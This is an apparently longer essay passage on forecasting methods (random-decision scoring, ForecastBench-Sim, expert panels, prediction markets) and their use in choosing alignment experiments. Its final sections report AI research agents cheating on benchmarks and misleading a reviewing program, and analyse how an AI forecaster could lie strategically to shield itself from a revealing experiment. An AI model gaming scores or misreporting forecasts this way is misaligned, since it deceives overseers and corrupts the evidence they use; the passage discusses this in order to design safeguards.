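The company can remove this incentive by making some decisions at random. After forecasting closes, it selects one decision in five by lottery and flips a coin to choose the product. In the other four, it follows the forecasts. It scores forecasters only on the decisions made by coin flip.

The forecaster can no longer influence which questions count, so honesty is now the better strategy. Correcting A honestly earns 0.09 if the coin selects A and nothing if it selects B, an average of 0.045. Adding the false forecast for B still earns 0.09 if the coin selects A but loses 0.25 if it selects B, an average of −0.08.

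The same coin solves the problem of inference. If a coin decided whether to introduce the mask mandate, severe waves would be equally common with and without one. The forecasts would be 270,000 deaths with a mandate and 300,000 without, and the difference would be the mandate's true effect. The organisation therefore has to ask forecasters what will happen if the coin selects each option.

The coin picks the worse product in one decision out of ten, which lowers the average success rate by four percentage points when the products' success rates are 30% and 70%. The company could use the coin less often, but it would then score fewer forecasts and have to offer larger prizes to keep the same expected reward. If it used the coin for one decision in a hundred, the prizes would need to be a hundred times as large as if it scored every forecast. The company also has to keep its promise to follow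 the coin when it picks an option that everyone thinks is bad.

The method suits organisations that make many similar, reversible decisions, such as which of several closely matched grant proposals to fund. A government would not decide at random whether to go to war, and it could not learn much from a single random decision.

### Replaying a strategy game

In a computer game, researchers can observe both outcomes of a choice. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) describes a Forecasting Research Institute benchmark built on Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations grow, trade and fight. Computer players play each game, and the benchmark freezes it at turn 60. Forecasters get a report of about 300 lines on each civilisation's cities, technology, money and history, and answer questions about turns 90 to 270, such as whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities.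 To measure the effect of a change, the researchers copy the saved game, alter one thing and continue from there.

Lee and colleagues have so far tried two changes, giving a civilisation a republican government and adding 500 gold to its treasury. By the paper's measure, all nine models gained from knowing about the change, by 0.013 to 0.062 on average. In a separate check, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score barely changed when the question included a condition that had no effect (0.165 against 0.169), but it rose to 0.360 with the switch to a republic. Lee and colleagues infer that the model was reacting to the change itself and not just to the conditional wording. This does not show that the model reacted correctly, and 0.360 is a poor score by ordinary standards. The researchers describe these tests as demonstrations, not a full study of causal forecasting.

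The ordinary questions were hard too. The nine models' average Brier scores ranged from 0.220 to 0.313, so some did worse than always answering 50%. Their average error was larger for the most distant turn than for the nearest. Models that predicted the game well also tended to do well on ForecastBench's real-world dataset questions, but the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.43. Freeciv has fixed rules and its computer players don't adapt as people do, so skill at predicting it may not transfer to politics or business.

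There is less evidence from real conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten reports, based on a conversation with the institute's staff, that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a test about a year earlier, apparently because they did not fully understand the concept. The staff thought AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on these questions but expected gradual improvement, and were preparing a new benchmark.

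### Forecasts of AI progress

AI progress is a useful test of group judgement because some forecasts that once seemed long-range have now resolved. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people, including superforecasters and domain experts, forecast long-term risks and nearer events and tried to persuade each other. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and domain experts had given 8.6%.

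One such miss proves little, because the tournament had 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. A well-calibrated forecaster who gives 38 independent events a 2.3% chance each will see at least one happen 59% of the time. Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate on the 38 questions overall. But both groups underestimated AI progress in general, so the olympiad result was not an isolated surprise.

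The experts' higher figure also shows a risk of reciprocal scoring. A superforecaster who believed the probability was 20%, but expected other superforecasters to say about 2%, would have earned more by reporting a number near 2%. Asking each group to predict the other's forecasts might at least have drawn attention to the disagreement.

More recent forecasts come from the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a repeated survey of AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others. In results published in February 2026, which Good Judgment quotes, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench by 2028. The median expert said 2030 and the median member of the public 2033. Five months later, the institute reported that the best systems had probably reached parity with the superforecasters. The forecasts could still prove right, because parity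 is not a clear win, but the later dates already look too late.

Many respondents doubted that beating that score would show skill at geopolitical questions, where data are sparse. Their forecasts of when the score would be beaten could still be wrong, whether or not those doubts were justified.

### Two explanations for the misses

One of Astral Codex Ten's two explanations for why forecasters keep underestimating AI is that they made a single large mistake. AI abilities tend to improve together, so if progress from 2022 to 2026 was faster than expected, forecasts about mathematics, coding and science would all be too low. By the formula for the effective number of judges, twenty questions whose errors have a correlation of 0.6 provide about as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones. A long list of misses from the same few years could therefore come from one piece of bad luck.

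The other explanation is that the usual forecasting method doesn't suit AI. Good forecasters normally start from how often similar events have happened and adjust slightly for what is different now. That works when the future resembles the past. For AI, it may do worse than reasoning from a general theory, such as the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it.

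The game offers a little evidence for the second explanation. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) uses it to test whether models rely too much on past regularities, in games that wars and regime changes sometimes interrupt. Lee and colleagues report from this work that, at the longest horizons, the model gave the civilisations' treasuries only a 10% chance of ending up below a certain level, but about half of them did. These errors came from unexpected collapses, though, rather than the kind of unexpected gains that forecasters of AI have missed.

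New forecasts for later periods would separate the explanations, whereas more questions about the same period would not. If forecasters made one large mistake and have since corrected it, their next forecasts should be too high about as often as too low. If the method is at fault, they will keep underestimating AI even after learning about the earlier misses. Astral Codex Ten says that forecasters have been too low every year, and mentions a summer 2026 forecast that gave AI only a 5% chance that year of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics. If each year's forecast had an independent, even chance of being too low, four in a row would happen one time in 16. That is suggestive, but a list of failures can leave out forecasts that were right or too high.

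Researchers could test the method directly by randomly assigning forecasters to start either from past rates or from trends in computing power and benchmark scores, then giving both groups the same questions about AI and other subjects. If past rates are the problem, the group using trends should do better on AI questions over several separate periods, though perhaps worse on other subjects. Using bots would make the experiment cheap, but they would have to work through the trends. Institute staff told Astral Codex Ten that a bot simply told to pretend it expects fast progress raises every AI forecast without working out the consequences.

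Organisers could also ask forecasters in advance how many events on a list of twenty will happen. Someone who gives each a 5% chance expects one on average, but if they think AI abilities rise and fall together, they should still allow a noticeable chance of ten or more. If AI then advances quickly and ten or more do happen, a forecaster who had allowed for this could reasonably call the result bad luck, while one who had considered it almost impossible would have misjudged how closely the questions were connected.

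## Using these methods in alignment research

Alignment researchers predict how experiments will turn out, rank proposals, check papers and assess claims about how future AI systems will behave. A collective intelligence network could help with all four tasks, but researchers can measure its accuracy only where they can later find out who was right.

| Task | Example | Answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting experimental results | Will method A reduce deception more than method B on these benchmarks? | Yes, once someone tests both |
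| Ranking proposals | Which 20 of 300 experiments should a lab run? | Partial, because results exist only for the experiments it runs |
| Checking papers | Does this proof contain an error? | Partial: planted errors and replications, but nothing comparable for importance |
| Judging long-run claims | Will this safety technique still work on a far more capable system? | None in time to help |

Even the top row is less secure than it looks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can't measure a highly capable system's alignment directly. They rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty, whose results can be checked against an answer key. They then have to judge, without an answer key, how much those results show about the system's behaviour in use.

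### Forecasting a researcher's conclusions

When a question can't be answered quickly, forecasters can predict what a trusted researcher would conclude after studying it. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* introduces a 2019 trial of this idea on LessWrong, a discussion site popular with alignment researchers. The trial's subject was economic history.

Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in books, chose ten claims from a history of the industrial revolution. She spent three minutes initially estimating how likely each was to be true. Forecasters then predicted what she would think after about 45 minutes of research, and the organisers picked eight at random for her to study. The forecasters didn't know which ones she would study, so they had a reason to work on all ten. With larger rewards, an organiser could ask for forecasts on a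 hundred claims and still need the researcher to study only eight.

The combined forecast of 19 people from the organisers' network scored about as well as giving a 70% chance to what happened. Van Nostrand's initial estimates and the forecasts of a separate group of paid online workers both scored as badly as giving it about a 5% chance. Most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim. The organisers suggest that much of it may have come simply from the forecasters being less certain than Van Nostrand had been.

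The trial had only eight results, all from one researcher. Van Nostrand also read the forecasters' sources, with their opinions and probabilities removed, before reaching her conclusions, so the forecasters could influence the answers they were predicting. They were paid most for matching her conclusions, whether or not she was right. The organisers estimated that the 19 forecasters cost 20% more than asking her directly. Bots would be far cheaper, but they would still be predicting her opinion.

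### Predicting which idea will work

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could predict which of two research ideas had done better on most of the benchmarks. They collected pairs of ideas compared in published papers, such as two ways of getting a model to break its safety rules. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and combined it with a program that searches earlier papers. The system chose correctly on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

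Leading models of the time scored about 50% without this training. That may understate their ability, because the researchers asked about each pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted a changed answer as wrong. A model that gave the same answer both times on 70% of pairs, and was right on 73% of those, would score 51%.

The researchers also recruited 25 experts to judge 45 pairs on five topics, including alignment. Five experts judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), while the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). This difference isn't statistically significant if the two results are treated as separate samples (p is about 0.13), although the paper calls it a large margin. The experts' score still suggests that a quick vote is a poor way to choose experiments.

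The most realistic test used 33 comparisons between a new, unpublished idea and an existing method. The system was right on 21 (63.6%), with a 95% interval of about 47% to 78%, so its accuracy may be no better than chance. If it is better, the system could save researchers a lot of time, because they had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea.

The system may also rely partly on superficial features. The researchers checked 289 possible features, such as how specialised an idea sounds. Accuracy averaged 81% when the feature favoured the better idea and 69% when it favoured the worse one. This would matter more if a lab used the system to train an idea-generating model, which could learn to produce ideas with the favoured features. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that smaller trained models can match or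 beat leading ones at this kind of task. It suggests using them to shortlist ideas, but does not show how well that would work.

### LessWrong's review markets

The lasting value of a piece of writing has no objective measure, so LessWrong uses a delayed vote. LessWrong explains that every winter its members nominate, review and vote on posts that are one to two years old. According to kave's *Announcing 'The LeastWrong' and review winner post pages* (2024), the top fifty go into a permanent collection, which has a section for technical AI safety.

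The site also links the review to prediction markets. When readers' votes bring a post's score to 100, a program opens a play-money market on Manifold about whether the post will make the top fifty. The price starts at 14%, roughly the share of such posts that succeed, since 364 posts from 2024 reached that score and about 50 would be chosen.

In *the lesswrong team was selling dollars for 86 cents*, a trader describes finding that many of these markets had no traders. One was about a post announcing the death of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, which readers had upvoted in sympathy but were unlikely to vote for as one of the year's best. The trader could buy "No" contracts for 86 units of play money and expect to receive 100. A market on an AI safety post, *Will "Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024" make the top fifty*, stood at 24% with one trader, and others that Manifold lists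 had between five and nine. Opening a market automatically is not enough to attract informed forecasts, though a bot could now do what this trader did by hand.

A fair test would compare these markets with a constant forecast of 14%, which has a Brier score of about 0.12. Even accurate prices would predict only what LessWrong's members will value, and members can value a safety argument that is wrong.

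### Whether producing or judging research is the scarce step

Better forecasts speed up research only if judging ideas is a bottleneck. Two studies from 2026 suggest that this depends on whether the work has a benchmark.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built AI researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten alignment failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). Five AI researchers worked in parallel on each failure for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, applied it for about half an hour on one processor, received a benchmark score and tried again. For all ten failures, the model trained with the highest-scoring method also beat the original model on a benchmark the AI researchers had never seen.

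For comparison, 28 human researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. The paper acknowledges that the comparison was uneven, because people could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the AI result was the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods differed only by random noise, the best would still score about 2.6 standard deviations above the average. The results on the hidden benchmark are therefore better evidence that the methods work than the comparison with human researchers is.

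An AI working as a researcher cost about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a person. Starting from a human idea did not improve its results. Ideas were plentiful, and a short experiment was enough to judge one. People were still needed to choose or build benchmarks that measure the right thing.

AI agents did much worse at research without a benchmark. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, one on the personas that language models adopt and the other on detecting when a model's data have changed. Each agent had six days and $3,000 of model use. The researchers who wrote the papers reviewed the agents' work and scored it 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents handled the engineering well, but they abandoned their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests.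 A further run with a different model had similar problems.

AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human reviewers. The agents' own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. This suggests that judging papers was easier than producing good ones. However, as Kirgis and colleagues note, both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as good. Including strong papers in the test would show whether the AI reviewers can tell good papers from poor ones. One outside reviewing tool had recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave it too much weight.

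The project also included a small forecasting exercise, in which twelve coauthors made predictions before seeing the results. They gave a median chance of 30% that the papers would earn at least a weak acceptance, and 60% that the agents would produce something of interest to the original authors, which the agents did. Eleven coauthors answered another question, and nine of them expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix, which did not happen. Two papers are too few to measure the coauthors' accuracy, but recording forecasts like these takes little effort and builds a track record.

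### A design for 300 experiments

Suppose that a lab has 300 proposed alignment experiments and can run only 20. The design below is an illustration, not a tested procedure.

Using forecasts to choose which of 300 experiments to run makes sense only if the experiments are expensive. If each took half an hour on one processor, as in Chen and colleagues' study, a lab could run all 300 in 150 processor-hours and would not need forecasts. If each took 103 hours of a researcher's time at $150 an hour, 20 experiments would cost about $310,000 and all 300 about $4.6 million.

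| Step | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Bots forecast every experiment | 300 at $1.40 each, or $420 | Price from Metaculus's survey; assumes that research questions cost the same |
| Experts forecast a random sample | 10 | Assumption |
| Experts forecast the experiments with the most disagreement between models | 30 | Assumption |
| Experts per experiment | 5, for 9.1 minutes each | Copied from the 45-pair test |
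| Experts' pay | $150 an hour | Copied from the study of ten alignment failures |
| The lab runs experiments at random | 5 | Assumption |
| The lab runs the most promising experiments | 15 | Assumption |

Each proposal first needs a precise question, such as whether a method will improve a hidden deception benchmark by ten points without a significant loss of general ability. The bot puts each question to four models from different developers and averages their probabilities. Copies of one model add little. Metaculus's best-scoring team had four bots, although Metaculus's data could not establish the ideal number. The $420 covers a single bot that divides its work among the four models, and four separate bots at $420 each would cost $1,680.

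Five experts then forecast ten experiments drawn at random from the 300, followed by the 30 others on which the models' forecasts differ most. When forecasts differ widely, at least one must be far from the right probability, so another opinion is especially useful. The experts answer before seeing the models' forecasts so that those forecasts aren't counted twice. Their work takes about 30 hours and costs $4,550, whereas having them forecast all 300 would cost about $34,000.

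The random sample is included because models that agree may share a mistake. If they share a serious mistake on 10% of the experiments, ten random draws have a 65% chance of including at least one of those experiments, though the experts still have to notice the mistake.

At first, the lab gives the models' average and the experts' average equal weight. This too is an assumption, since the lab has no record of which is better and can't yet apply the two-judge rule. For experiments that the experts haven't forecast, the lab uses only the models' average.

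The lab next selects five experiments by lottery from the ten in the random sample. Without these five, it would never learn whether the proposals it rejects would have worked. Random selection also protects honest reporting. The lab then picks 15 of the remaining proposals, based on each one's chance of success and the value of succeeding. Experts forecast any of these 15 they have not already seen, for up to $1,700, so that the lab can compare experts and models on the same 20 experiments. All the forecasts cost less than $7,000, about 2% of the cost of running the 20 experiments.

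The forecasts help more when they separate successes from failures better. The table assumes that 20% of the proposals would succeed, that the lab picks its 15 proposals by forecast probability alone, and that the forecasts for successes and for failures follow bell curves of equal width.

| Chance that a success has a higher forecast than a failure | Expected successes among the 15 |
|---|---|
| 50% (no skill) | 3 |
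| 64% | 6 |
| 77% | 10 |

The lower two percentages are the scores of Wen and colleagues' trained system on the 45 pairs and on the full test. These scores may not carry over to ranking 300 unrelated proposals, which is a different task from choosing between two methods for one goal. Untrained models might have no skill. The lab should therefore first test its bots on its own past experiments whose results it has never published.

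### What 20 outcomes can show

Six successes out of 15 would be encouraging but could still be due to chance. If 20% of all proposals work, 15 picked at random would produce six or more successes about 6% of the time. The lab would also have to estimate the overall success rate. If one of the five lottery experiments succeeded, the 95% interval for that rate would run from about 4% to 62%.

Twenty outcomes are too few to measure a forecaster's accuracy precisely. If a forecaster is on the right side of 50% in 14 of 20 cases, the 95% interval for their long-run success rate is about 48% to 85%, and guessing by coin flip would do at least as well 6% of the time.

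Comparing experts with models is harder still. Assume that the gap between their Brier scores on a single experiment has a standard deviation of 0.2. The 95% margin of error for the average gap over 20 experiments is then

1.96 × 0.2 / √20 = 0.088

A gap of 0.02 would be worth knowing about, but the lab would need about 385 experiments to narrow the margin to that size, and it has fewer proposals than that. Using 200 past experiments would narrow the margin to 0.028 immediately, provided that neither the models nor the experts knew the results.

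The weights should therefore move only slightly after one round. One possible rule gives n new results a share of n / (n + 50) in setting the weights, which is 29% for 20 results. If the results alone favoured giving the experts 80% of the weight, their weight would rise from 50% to 59%. Tiwari and colleagues' more cautious formula would make no change until the eighth round. In the meantime, the results can reveal gross errors, such as a model that misreads the questions.

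### Proposals for larger networks

In *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yang and Sandberg (2023) argue that better group judgement would help with many dangers at once, including pandemics, nuclear war and AI. They recommend groups whose members have different knowledge and ways of thinking, and cite a proposal to reward people who are right when the majority is wrong. In a network of bots, such a reward would encourage developers to build forecasters unlike the existing ones. It could also encourage unlikely guesses, which would earn a large reward when they happened to be right.

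Chen and colleagues propose training models to predict whether a safety method will work, so that a lab can save its slowest experiments for the most promising ideas. They also propose a forecaster that would learn from one generation of AI systems to predict new alignment failures in the next. Its predictions could be checked against each new generation, but there have been few generations, and related systems are likely to fail in related ways.

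Members of a network can share results as well as forecasts. In one study, AI researchers posted every result and its code on a common forum. On sycophancy, they closed 23.3% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score when they had the forum, and 17.1% when they didn't. Each figure comes from a single run, so the difference may be due to chance.

Funders could use forecasts to assess more applications than their judges have time to study. *Forum ranking system prototype* describes Manifold markets that let traders predict how entries in a contest would rank before the judges had decided. The funder Open Philanthropy ran the contest to find new causes. An alignment funder could collect forecasts on every application and have its judges study only a random sample, as in the 2019 trial. Judges' time would still limit such a system, as raters' time limits Community Notes.

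### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that the central questions have no known answers to check judgements against. Bowkis and colleagues describe the goal of automated alignment research as an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next AI system is not covertly pursuing its own objective. In most sciences, later work corrects earlier mistakes, but here a mistaken assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone finds the error. A good record on short experiments would not prove that the network's overall assessment was right.

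The assessment rests on smaller claims, some of which can be tested, such as whether an audit finds a flaw that researchers have planted. Forecasts can show which of the testable claims are weak, and structured argument may help with the others. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate between two AI systems. It did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer (51.3% before, 48.8% after). The researchers could measure accuracy only because the topics had known answers.

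Another objection is that aggregation does not create ideas. A vote on 300 proposals can't produce one better than all of them, and the agents that received repeated criticism of their papers did not find a better approach. But the way a network selects ideas can change what its members propose. Chen and colleagues' AI researchers tended to settle on one approach, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. In two further runs, the AI researchers could use only methods that a language model judged sufficiently novel. In a separate behavioural audit, the best novel method did much better than the usual one on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Rewarding novelty can widen the search, but the network still has to test the new methods.

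Similar models also share blind spots, which can make a large body of evidence misleading. Suppose ten studies each have a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous system. If their errors are independent, the chance of all ten doing so is one in ten billion. But if all ten depend on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and would all clear the system if it were, the chance is at least 5%. Bowkis and colleagues warn that this can ruin an assessment even when the uncertainty reported for each study is correct. Using models from different developers and having experts check work at random reduces the risk. Forecasters can also estimate separately how likely the shared assumption is to be false, which at least makes the weak point visible.

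Finally, an AI member may report strategically. In Chen and colleagues' study, 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%) involved cheating. Two-thirds of these involved resubmitting an unchanged model to get a better score by chance, and a fifth involved trying to mislead the program that reviewed proposals. The researchers note that their systems were not trying hard to avoid detection.

A proper scoring rule gives little protection against a system with a strong incentive to lie about one question. Suppose a model lowers its forecast of an experiment's success from an honest 70% to 40%, to prevent the experiment from exposing a flaw in it. Its expected Brier score on that experiment gets worse by 0.3², or 0.09. Averaged over 300 experiments, the penalty is 0.0003, which is too small to notice. If the lab then decides not to run the experiment, it can't score the forecast, so there is no penalty.

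In the 300-experiment design, a false forecast from one model would probably differ from the other three, and that disagreement would send the experiment to the experts. If all four models gave the same false answer, the experiment would have only a 1 in 30 chance of reaching the experts through the random sample and a 1 in 60 chance of being chosen by the lottery to run. The lab should raise those chances for experiments that test the forecasting models themselves, or keep those models from forecasting them.
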